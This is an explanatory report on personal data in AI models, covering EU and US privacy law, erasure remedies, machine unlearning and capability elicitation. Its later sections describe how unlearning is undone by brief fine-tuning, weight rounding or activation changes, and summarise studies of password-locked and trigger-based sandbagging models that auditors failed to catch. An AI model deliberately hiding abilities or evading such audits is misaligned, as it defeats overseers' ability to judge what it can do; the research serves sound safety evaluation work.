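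### EDPS v SRB

In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on whether the same information can be personal data for one organisation and not for another. After the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular, an EU agency called the Single Resolution Board (SRB) collected comments from shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the agency should have told these people that Deloitte would receive them.

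*The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025) summarises the judgment. Coded data is not always personal data for everyone, because the coding may prevent a recipient from identifying anybody. But the agency's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, and it knew who they were at that point, so it made no difference whether Deloitte could identify them later. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, reads the judgment as confirming that whether data is personal depends on who holds it.

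The case did not involve AI, and it gives developers only limited help. Deloitte received comments without names, whereas Heron supplies the name and the address together. The duty to inform also arose at collection, so a developer that copies a forum full of names can't escape that duty by arguing that its finished model is anonymous. The ruling may help users of models more. If the Court applied the same approach to extraction, Heron's weights could be personal data for the developer, who can search the training collection and prompt the model accordingly, but not for a customer who only gets refusals.

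The judges held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expressed it, and that an authority need not examine its content, purpose or effects to establish this. This makes the HmbBfDI's position harder to defend, because it relies on a narrow reading of "relating to".

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation merely because somebody else could identify the person. The EDPB and the EDPS objected. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* quotes their advice that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not".

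The member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they kept the existing definition. An earlier Council working paper proposed moving the "means reasonably likely" test from the GDPR's introductory recitals into its binding articles and asking the EDPB for an opinion on anonymisation. That would strengthen the legal basis for the EDPB's approach to models.

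Another part of the package could matter more to AI companies. *AI* (2026), an article by noyb, a privacy campaign group that opposes the change, reports that the member states' text would generally presume a legitimate interest in using personal data for AI. If this became law, people could still object, but fewer could demand erasure on the ground that the training was unlawful.

The Commission's original proposal would also require a developer who discovers sensitive data in a model, such as health information, to remove it or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the outputs. This is a useful compromise because it accepts that a model can contain personal data but doesn't require a company to rebuild the model for every item. None of this is law yet. Parliament has to agree its own position before negotiations with the member states can begin, and *Digital Omnibus*, from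 the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in December 2026 that a dispute inside Parliament's largest group had paused its talks.

### California's AB 1008

Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called Hamburg's conclusion controversial. A month later, California's governor signed AB 1008, which supports the opposite conclusion. The law, in force since January 2025, amended the state's consumer privacy act to say that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed files, encrypted files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

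Under the law, a company in California can't defend itself by saying that its model holds only numbers. But the wording refers to systems and what they are "capable" of outputting, so it's unclear whether it covers a model's weights when a filter successfully blocks personal data from the outputs. The law also states no limit on how much effort it can take to extract the data, although the act's general definition covers only information that someone could reasonably link to a person or household.

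Even after the change, a person may have no right to make a company delete her personal information from a model. California's right to delete applies only to information that a business collected from the consumer, and a developer that copied someone's address from a forum didn't collect it from that person. The act also excludes much publicly available information.

### One request for erasure

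Suppose Heron Chat's safeguards fail and it tells a user that Anna Keller, a private person, lives at a particular address and has a conviction for fraud. The address is correct and comes from the forum post in Heron's training data, but Keller has no such conviction. She asks the company to erase both statements.

The company should first find out where the chatbot got Keller's address and the claim that she was convicted of fraud. If it looked them up on the web, the weights might contain neither. So the company's staff switch off web search and ask the model about Keller 1,000 times. The address appears in 300 answers. Random guessing among the 50,000 homes in her city would produce it an average of 0.02 times, so it is almost certainly in the weights. The fraud conviction appears in 30 answers, while others mention theft or tax evasion. The model gives convictions to people the staff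 have made up about as often as it does to Keller, so it is inventing hers and has no record of any.

Keller has a right to erasure if the company processed her data unlawfully, or if she objects and the company has no overriding reason to continue. It's hard to think of such a reason for keeping a private person's address in a chatbot. An exception for freedom of expression might protect true information about a politician's conviction, but it is unlikely to protect a made-up claim that Keller was convicted of a crime. The GDPR also requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. The company normally has a month to respond to either request.

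Under the HmbBfDI's reading of the law, the company would have to deal only with its chatbot's inputs and outputs in Hamburg. Under the EDPB's approach, Keller's claim also covers the weights, because the staff got her address by asking ordinary questions. An authority would still consider whether a remedy was technically and financially feasible before ordering it.

### What each remedy changes

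The company has four main options.

| Remedy | What changes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Software around the model | The address in the weights |
| Fine-tuning to refuse | How the model responds to questions about Keller | The address, behind the refusal |
| Unlearning | The weights, with the aim of removing the address | Traces that further training could revive |
| Retraining without the post | All the weights | Old copies, and the same address from other pages |

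A filter is cheap and quick, and it has a legal precedent in *Google Spain* (2014), where the Court of Justice held that a person can make a search engine remove links from the results for their name, even if the pages themselves remain online. But a filter that recognises Anna Keller's address has to keep a record of it, so the company creates a new list of the details that people wanted erased. A filter that blocks her name also stops the chatbot from discussing anyone else called Anna Keller. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had been to prison.

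Fine-tuning the model to refuse questions about private people's addresses would protect other people as well as Keller and wouldn't need a list. Unlearning goes further because it aims to remove the fact, though researchers disagree about whether it removes knowledge or only hides it. Retraining from scratch is the most reliable way to remove the address, provided the company finds every page that mentions it, but for a large model it could cost many millions.

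This ranking reverses for the false conviction. No document in the training data mentions it, so retraining has nothing to leave out, and the new model could invent another crime. Unlearning has no stored fact to target either. The best remedy is probably to fine-tune the model to say that it knows nothing about private people, with a filter as a backup. A rule that always preferred the deepest change to the weights would therefore give Keller a good remedy for her address but a poor one for the conviction.

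For the address, a developer could reasonably add a filter or refusal at once, then try unlearning if it can pass a good test, and delete the forum post before training the next model. Developers replace their models often enough that this last step takes little extra work. The EDPB similarly recommends a gap between collecting data and using it, so that people can exercise their rights first.

### What has happened to real complaints

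The few European cases that have ended have led to little change in model weights. When Italy let ChatGPT resume service in April 2023, OpenAI had given people a way to request the erasure of inaccurate information, but said that correcting it was technically impossible. The Italian authority accepted this. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without first establishing a legal basis, and ordered a public information campaign, but it did not order the company to delete or retrain a model. OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

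The social network X agreed in 2024 to stop using certain public posts by Europeans to train its chatbot, Grok. The agreement ended a court case brought by Ireland's data protection authority, but it did not settle what should happen to anything Grok had already learned from those posts. The same day, the authority sent questions about personal data in AI models to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

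Two complaints by noyb raise Keller's problem more directly. In 2024 the group complained that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong birth date for a public figure. OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could only block answers about the person, which would have blocked other information too. In 2025 noyb complained on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. The answer also included his real home town and the correct number of children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but that doesn't show what remains in the weights.

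The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says European authorities can order a company to erase part of an unlawful dataset or, if that is not possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself.

### Attributes a model infers

A model can also reveal something about a person that it never stored. *Beyond Memorization* (2023), a study that the EDPB cites, tested whether language models could infer details such as age, income and location from comments by 520 Reddit users. The best model, GPT-4, agreed with human labellers on its first guess about 85% of the time. In one example, a commenter complained about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. The comment never named the city, but the model needed only general knowledge to guess it.

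A model's inference is still personal data once the model applies it to someone. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that information which indirectly reveals a person's sexual orientation gets the same protection as a direct statement. The California Consumer Privacy Act's definition of personal information expressly includes inferences that a business draws to build a consumer profile. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general said that people can ask to see these inferences even when the business drew them from public information.

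Erasing an inference from the weights makes little sense. If Keller wrote the comment and Heron inferred that she lives in Melbourne, the clue came from the user's prompt, and the weights supplied only a fact about Australian road rules. Removing that fact would harm people who want to know how to drive there. Keller's complaint is about how the model was used, so the remedy has to apply to the outputs, any profile the company stores, and the people who ask for such guesses.

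Some cases fall between a stored fact and an inference. The CNIL describes a model that predicts lung cancer risk from patients' addresses, medical histories and habits. In thinly populated areas, its scores could reveal whether a particular patient in the training data has cancer, even though the model stores no sentence about that patient. Because the model retains information from that patient's record, removing the record and retraining could help.

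### American orders to delete algorithms

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than European authorities in ordering companies to delete models, and it has done so without deciding whether the models contain personal data. It reasons that a company shouldn't keep the benefit of data it obtained or used unlawfully. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement.

In 2021 Everalbum, a photo storage company, settled allegations that it had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required it to delete those photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. In 2022 the weight-loss company WW and its subsidiary Kurbo settled allegations that their app had collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. They paid $1.5 million and had to destroy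 algorithms derived from the data.

In its 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, by contrast, the FTC objected mainly to how the company had used face recognition, which had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using the technology for security purposes for five years. It also required the company to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

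None of these orders depended on whether personal data could be extracted from the model. The FTC objected to the companies' conduct, so even a model that had memorized nothing would have had to be deleted. This remedy is much easier to apply than the EDPB's test because nobody has to attack the model, but it can also destroy a model that poses no privacy risk. All three companies settled, so no court ruled on whether the FTC could have imposed the same terms on an unwilling defendant.

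The orders covered fairly small, special-purpose systems. The FTC does not appear to have made any company delete a large generative model. The Everalbum order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the data, and the same words in an order against a chatbot company could require it to delete a model because of a tiny fraction of the training text. The order might also cover later models trained on the first one's outputs. A settlement that required the company to delete the unlawful data and leave it out of the next model would be far cheaper, but the company would meanwhile keep the benefit that the FTC's remedy is supposed to take away.

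## Whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it

Destroying a model because some of its training data was unlawful also destroys everything it learned lawfully. Unlearning would be more precise, because it aims to remove only a certain text, fact or ability. Researchers have proposed many unlearning methods, and most appear to work when someone questions the model afterwards. But researchers have also tested some of these methods by training the model a little more, and with most of them the model recovered much of what it had apparently lost.

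### What complete removal would mean

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, consider one person's records fully unlearned if the process produces the same models, with the same probabilities, as training without those records from the start. The definition uses probabilities because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the documents, so the same data could produce many different models. If unlearning meets this standard, nobody could tell from a model whether the developer had unlearned the records or never trained on them.

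This definition applies to records, so even perfect unlearning of a record can leave its information in the model if that information also appears elsewhere, as Anna Keller's address might.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal for a fact instead. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the right answer were 1949 and not 1948, training would have produced slightly different weights. After complete unlearning the answer should make no difference to the weights, apart from random variation. In symbols:

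I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and Y is the answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much the weights reveal about the answer. A model that has learned to refuse the question fails this standard because its weights still depend on the year.

An inspector can't check either definition by examining a model's weights. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that two models trained on the same data can have different weights, and that models trained on different data can have the same weights.

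### Retraining only part of a model

Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the computation needed for retraining by dividing the training data into separate shards and training one small model on each. The system combines their outputs by vote to produce each answer. A deletion request affects only the model whose shard held the data. Each shard is further divided into slices, and the developer saves a copy of the weights before adding each slice. If the data was in slice 31 of 50, the developer goes back to the copy saved before slice 31 and retrains from there without it.

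With 20 shards of 50 slices, this method handled eight requests on a dataset of customers' purchases 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, although starting from an already trained model reduced that loss.

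The method gives a real guarantee, but it is poorly suited to large language models. A model trained on only a twentieth of the data learns less, and the developer has to plan for deletion before training begins. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that nobody can convert an existing model such as Llama 3 405B to this design. Most developers who want a language model to unlearn something therefore have to adjust its existing weights.

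### Gradient ascent

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which for each token is

loss = −log P(token | the text before it)

A token with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training update on the text to be forgotten, so each step raises the loss and makes the text less likely. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) reported that this worked on chosen passages with little or no harm to larger models' general performance.

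The loss has no upper limit, however, so the procedure can go on changing the weights long after the passage has become unlikely. Researchers usually add a second term to protect everything else. The combined method, gradient difference, minimises

−(loss on text to forget) + α × (loss on text to keep)

A larger α protects the model's other abilities better but weakens the forgetting. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, cite a benchmark on which a model trained with gradient ascent lost nearly all of its usefulness without a protective term and 18% with one.

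### RMU and the WMDP benchmark

Gradient ascent needs particular passages to work on, but a developer worried about weapons wants to remove a whole subject. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test for this purpose, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in the paper's conference version. It also introduced a method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU).

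The questions, which cost more than $200,000 to develop, cover knowledge close to the dangerous material and leave out the most sensitive details. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows.

RMU works on activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. The developer picks a layer and a random direction, u, then trains the model to minimise

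‖new activations on hazardous text − c × u‖² + α × ‖new activations on harmless text − old activations on harmless text‖²

The first term pushes the activations for every hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, and the constant c sets how far away that point is. This leaves little usable information for the later layers. The second term keeps the activations for harmless text as they were. The formula does not refer to the hazardous facts themselves, so a model could satisfy it by disrupting how a fact is retrieved while the fact remains in the weights.

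Li and colleagues reported that their method greatly reduced WMDP scores, mostly preserved general ability and withstood the attacks they tried. They argued that an unlearned model would be safer even if someone got past its safeguards, because the knowledge would be gone, but later experiments undermined that argument.

### Why a low score is weak evidence

In one experiment, the unlearning method RMU lowered a Llama model's score on the four-choice WMDP biology questions from 70% to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model can score 26% because it has forgotten the material, because it has become incoherent, or because unlearning has blocked its usual way of reaching the answer. A score of 5% would be good evidence that the model still has the knowledge, since it would have to recognise the right answers to avoid them so consistently.

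The test also has flaws. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. The form of the question matters too. Deeb and Roger describe earlier work in which researchers used several methods, including changing the question format, to recover information about the world of Harry Potter from a model that had supposedly unlearned it.

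Researchers have continued to rely on such scores. *K-Bench* (2026) observes that methods that change a model's weights assume that its answers to a set of test questions are enough to show what knowledge remains. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) compares a new method with RMU by accuracy on WMDP questions. The new method scored lower on the hazardous subjects and slightly higher on general knowledge, which is an improvement but can't establish that the hazardous knowledge is gone.

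### Relearning tests

A relearning test trains the unlearned model briefly and measures how much of the unlearned material it recovers. The training might teach the model the material again rather than reveal knowledge it still had, so Deeb and Roger designed their test to rule this out.

The researchers used facts that nobody can work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events. They had the model unlearn all of the facts, then retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. Retraining on the 628 can't teach the model the rest, so if it gets the 157 right, it must still have had them after unlearning.

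The researchers mainly used the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Their main comparison included only versions that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other subjects. On facts from the original training, the unlearned models scored at least 88% as high after retraining as the original model did after the same retraining.

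That percentage needs a correction for guessing, because a model with no knowledge would still score 25%. If the original model scores 80%, an unlearned model at 88% of that scores about 70%. It has then recovered about 83% of the original's advantage over guessing, which means most of the knowledge was still there.

The results were very different for invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning just before unlearning. Two of the three methods kept recovery below 35%, close to what guessing would give. Many unlearning studies teach a model made-up facts in this way because it is convenient, and their results may make unlearning look much more effective than it is for facts from the original training. As a check on the test, a model that had never seen the birthdays reached only 31.2% after the retraining, so the retraining taught it very little.

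Passing this test wouldn't prove that the knowledge was removed. A method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might pass, because uncovering some facts would not uncover the rest. The test also works only for knowledge that can be split into separate facts. It could cover the boiling points and reaction names in Heron's chemistry, but the ability to plan an experiment doesn't divide into 785 independent pieces.

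### Knowledge that returns when weights are rounded

Developers and users often quantize a model, which means rounding its weights so that it takes up less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. Zhang and colleagues found that quantization can undo unlearning even when nobody is trying to.

With N bits for each weight, the gap between the permitted values is

Δ = (largest weight in the group) / 2^(N−1)

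where "largest" ignores minus signs. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. With four bits the gap is 0.1, so every weight moves to the nearest tenth. If unlearning changed a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both values become 0.5 and the change disappears. With eight bits the gap is 0.00625, and the two values remain distinct.

Unlearning methods usually change a model's weights very little, because larger changes damage its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues used news articles and the Harry Potter books to test methods that protect those abilities. On average, the unlearned models retained 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. Rounding the models' weights to four bits raised that average to 83%. In one test on the books, the figure rose from 13% to about 89%.

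Larger changes to the weights reduce the problem. Zhang and colleagues made these changes only to the parts of the model most closely connected with the text to forget, but the results depended heavily on the settings. A developer who tests only the full-precision version of a model has therefore not tested the version many people will run.

### Tests that modify the model

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods on the same Llama model. They tried to recover the unlearned biology knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of attack that changed the weights or activations. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for the original model and four of the methods. The last column gives a score for the quality of longer answers.

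| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on the model | Answer quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting would have seemed to remove nearly all the knowledge if an examiner could only prompt the model, but modifying the model recovered almost all of it. The fine-tuning attacks needed at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and a single step restored more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Tamper attack resistance held up best, but the model could barely write a fluent answer, so it had little ability left to protect.

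Fine-tuning tests are also useful for models whose weights stay on a company's servers. Che and colleagues tested 65 models, counting different stages of each method. On 64 of them, fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own private prompt attacks, and fine-tuning matched or beat them on 60 of the 65. A developer can't try every prompt that users might invent, but can use a short fine-tuning run as a cautious estimate of what those prompts might recover. All 65 models came from one Llama model, so the pattern may differ for other models.

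### Unlearning methods in 2026

Researchers can now better explain why forgotten knowledge returns so easily. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that existing methods mostly alter the strongest patterns in a model's activations, and that relearning quickly reverses those changes. Its own method also alters weaker patterns, and most of those changes survived the attack. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that one common method leaves the weights at a point where a small change restores the old behaviour, so some researchers train the model towards a more stable point.

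Less encouragingly, the same survey reports that researchers raised an unlearned model's score on the WMDP biology questions to 64.7%, slightly above its 64.4% before unlearning, by altering its activations without changing its weights. The survey also describes a side effect of unlearning in which words from the forgotten texts spoil the model's answers to harmless questions that contain them.

*UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) still found relearning substantially more effective than prompt attacks against the methods it tested. Testing has at least become more systematic. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of attacks and measures both harmful answers and general ability after each attack. It would have immediately exposed the weakness of tamper attack resistance.

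Some products sold as unlearning aren't designed to remove knowledge. *K-Bench* describes methods that block or alter information while the model is running but leave its weights unchanged. Like filters, these methods offer no protection once people can download the weights.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried removing the material before training, by filtering a large training collection in two stages. A word search first passed every document with fewer than two terms from a list of specialist biology vocabulary, which was over 90% of them. A small classifier could then be used to select which of the remaining documents to exclude. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and excluded every document that the word search had flagged, about 8% of the main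 collection.

They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. To keep models from guessing answers from the options, they removed WMDP questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and they also used a version of the test in which a model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no noticeable loss in general abilities.

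The filtered models also resisted relearning far better than unlearned ones. When fine-tuned for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology papers, they held up more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. If it is hard to teach the subject in 10,000 steps to a model that never learned it, the 16 steps Che and colleagues used are unlikely to have taught it to the unlearned Llama models, which must have had most of it already.

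The attack's ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two specialised processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands. They think attackers would find it harder to collect good documents, which is plausible but untested.

A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information supplied in its prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions about biology papers, then gave the filtered models each question with a summary of the relevant paper. The models answered well because they could still read and reason about biology. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text and is closely related to representation rerouting, largely prevented them from doing so. None of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. Someone who already has the paper may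 not need the model, though a beginner might still want the paper explained.

The models in this study were small, and the tests measured factual knowledge. Other researchers have had less success filtering out toxic language, perhaps because a model can produce it without having been trained on any particular document. Filtering also doesn't help a person whose data has already been used to train a model.

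### Copying the unlearned model and deleting part of a model

A developer can also unlearn first and then train a new model to imitate the result. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses this approach.

The new model starts from random weights and learns only from the old model's predictions, so knowledge that the old model never shows is unlikely to be passed on. O'Brien and colleagues regard this work as a proof of concept because its models had at most 500 million parameters and its relearning attacks ran for at most 500 steps. The method is also expensive. The developer doesn't have to sort the training data but must pay for a second training run, since the copy trained for as many steps as the original.

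*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead describes a way to prepare for deletion during the first training run. The developer reserves some weights for a subject such as biology. When the model trains on a document labelled as biology, only those weights can change, so they store what the model learns from it. The developer can later erase them.

In a model trained on Wikipedia, this gave a better balance between losing biology and keeping other subjects than either of two data filters. It also tolerated labelling mistakes. If a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from it normally, but with this method even unlabelled biology articles mostly changed the reserved weights. The method could suit a company that wants to give approved biologists the full model and everyone else the reduced one. It is much less practical for protecting Anna Keller's address, because nobody would have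 known to reserve weights for it.

### Removal, suppression and misuse

Bogen and colleagues argue that people use the word "unlearning" for different aims, such as removing the influence of particular training data from the weights or suppressing certain outputs. Policymakers often hope that either will also prevent misuse. Achieving one of these three goals doesn't guarantee the others.

Removing data can still leave a model able to produce the unwanted output, just as filtering outputs leaves the data in the weights. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training collection had no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It could still draw a recognisable Mickey, because the collection included people's holiday photographs from places like Disney World. A developer who wanted to prevent this by removing data would have to decide whether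 to delete those photographs too, and perhaps pictures of other cartoon mice.

Dangerous knowledge is even harder to define, since a model might derive the formula of a toxic molecule from ordinary school chemistry. A user can also put removed information back through the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues' experiment confirmed. A harmless answer may give a dangerous person the one detail they were missing, and no change to the weights can control what people do with an answer.

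Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance, and advise lawmakers to expect reasonable best efforts. Their doubt seems justified, but "best efforts" is too vague to be much use on its own. A developer could run gradient ascent for a few hours, show a regulator some low test scores and claim to have met the standard.

### What a legal duty could require

A law could require developers to say whether they aim to remove knowledge or only hide it, as Deeb and Roger recommend for research papers. The evidence a regulator should ask for depends on the answer.

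If the duty is to remove a document's influence, the best evidence is the training record. An auditor can check that the document is missing from the data and that the new training run began from random weights, or from a copy saved before the model saw the document. This is ordinary auditing, and it doesn't depend on anyone's skill at attacking models. It works only if the developer retrains, and it can't show whether the model learned the same information from another document.

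If the developer has adjusted the existing weights, the regulator can require a relearning test. Suppose 785 private people ask the company behind Heron to erase their addresses. After unlearning, an auditor retrains a copy of the model on 628 of the addresses, chosen at random, and tests it on the remaining 157. If the copy produces none of the 157, the auditor can be 95% confident that this method would recover fewer than about 2% of such addresses. The auditor should run the same test on a model that never learned the addresses, to allow for lucky guesses, and on any rounded version that the company distributes. The auditor must then destroy the retrained copy, because it contains hundreds of addresses that people wanted erased.

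The test can't give Keller the same assurance about her own address, because a single fact can't be divided into groups. She would have to rely on the result for the whole batch and on direct questions to the model about her.

A duty to suppress an output is easier to check, because the regulator can question the finished model and repeat the test after each update. Testing a model can't show that a developer has prevented all misuse, and a law requiring that would leave developers guessing what they had to do.

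No relearning test can prove that knowledge is absent, because a better attack may succeed later. A workable duty would specify the tests, the amount of retraining and the highest acceptable recovery rate, and require the developer to repeat the tests when methods improve. If someone later recovered an address from Heron, a court could determine from documents whether the company had run the required tests honestly.

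## Testing for abilities that ordinary use does not show

Relearning tests look for knowledge that a developer has tried to remove. Safety testers also worry about abilities that nobody has tried to remove. A model's answers to ordinary requests are a poor guide to how much a determined user could get out of it.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does a task well on typical inputs. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt makes it do the task well, and a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking a model to translate French words like a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary isn't. By this definition, a model doesn't possess an ability that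 appears only after fine-tuning, however easy the fine-tuning is. The definition works for a chatbot that people can only type to, but it is too narrow for an open-weight model, which anyone can fine-tune.

### Layers of elicitation

The easiest way to bring out more of a model's abilities is to change the prompt. Small differences in wording or format can matter a good deal. Greenblatt and colleagues mention earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. But testers can't count on finding a prompt that reveals what a model can do.

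Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success, as they do with memorized passages. They help an attacker only if failed attempts do no harm and success is easy to recognise. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that a hacker usually knows when a break-in has worked. Someone studying a copy of a program can also start over as often as they like, whereas a login page may lock the account after a few failures.

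Testers can also let each attempt run longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of hard tasks, with much larger token budgets than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, they allowed 5 million tokens per attempt, compared with the 64,000 that published tests typically allow. Larger budgets substantially raised scores on that exam and on tests of mathematics, cybersecurity and command-line work. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a small fixed budget may understate a new model's abilities more than an older one's.

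Letting models submit several answers helped on every test in the main experiment. Telling them which answers were wrong helped most on the exam and on a software engineering test. An attacker breaking into a computer sees which attempts fail, but someone asking Heron about hazardous chemistry would have to run an experiment to learn which answers were wrong.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that AI agents solved more hacking exercises when they could spend more on each one, but that extra spending hardly improved their results on a defensive task. In the defensive task, agents often spent the extra money on more database searches after they had already missed the key clue.

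A model can also do more with tools and agent software, which let it run programs, see the results and plan its next step. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques of this kind and expressed each gain as how many times more training computation would produce the same improvement. If a web browser raises a model's score by ten points, and training the model with five times as much computation would have done the same, the browser's gain is five. Most of the techniques had gains above five, and some above 20. The review included no new experiments and covered models that are now old, so its figures are mainly useful as a rough guide to the size of the gains.

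Wei and colleagues measured what an attacker could achieve on a small budget. They allowed an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters eight hours of computing on one high-end processor, which costs a few tens of dollars to rent. They compared five ways to use that time: more attempts, longer attempts, better prompts, better agent software, and training the model on its own successful answers. The model's success rate on exercises from a high-school hacking contest could rise by more than 40% in relative terms (a rise from 50% to 70% would be a 40% gain). The exact gain is uncertain because the test had only 36 exercises. The improvement required no outside information or help from a stronger model.

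Refusals can also make a capable model look weak, so a developer who wants to measure ability has to test a version without safeguards. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to get round its safeguards against hacking, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, but it would look worse to anyone who judged the two models by how often they helped in those tests.

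Fine-tuning goes further than the other layers because it changes the weights. Davidson and colleagues put its typical cost at under 1% of the original training cost. Fine-tuning tests are especially relevant before a developer releases weights to the public, since other people will then be able to fine-tune the model too. As with relearning tests, a long training run could teach the model the ability instead of revealing it. Sometimes a single worked example is enough to bring out the ability, and one example can teach the model very little.

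### Studies with a known hidden ability

Nobody knows the true limit of an ordinary model's abilities, so testers can't tell how much they have missed. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by hiding an ability themselves. They trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The score with the password showed the models' true ability, so the researchers could measure how much of it they recovered without the password.

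Fine-tuning quickly recovered most of the ability that the researchers had locked behind a password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good example was often enough. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, probably because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Training on one kind of problem also recovered abilities locked with a different password. But when the examples were often wrong, the models recovered less, no matter how many examples they received. If a model's hidden ability exceeds that of any human expert, people may be unable to write good examples.

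*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) also tried to recover abilities from password-locked models. The testers in both studies knew that the models had hidden abilities, which an outside inspector wouldn't know. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) therefore ran a contest between two teams in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. (Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability.) One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the input contained a trigger. The other team had to identify those two.

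The testers first had 160 person-hours to question the models, read their answers and examine their internal activity. They classified one model out of five correctly, which is worse than guessing. They suspected all three honest models, and the only model they were confident about deploying was one of the two that were sandbagging. Yew, one of the honest ones, was a small model to which the other team had added layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model with suspiciously low scores. The testers were 95% sure it was sandbagging.

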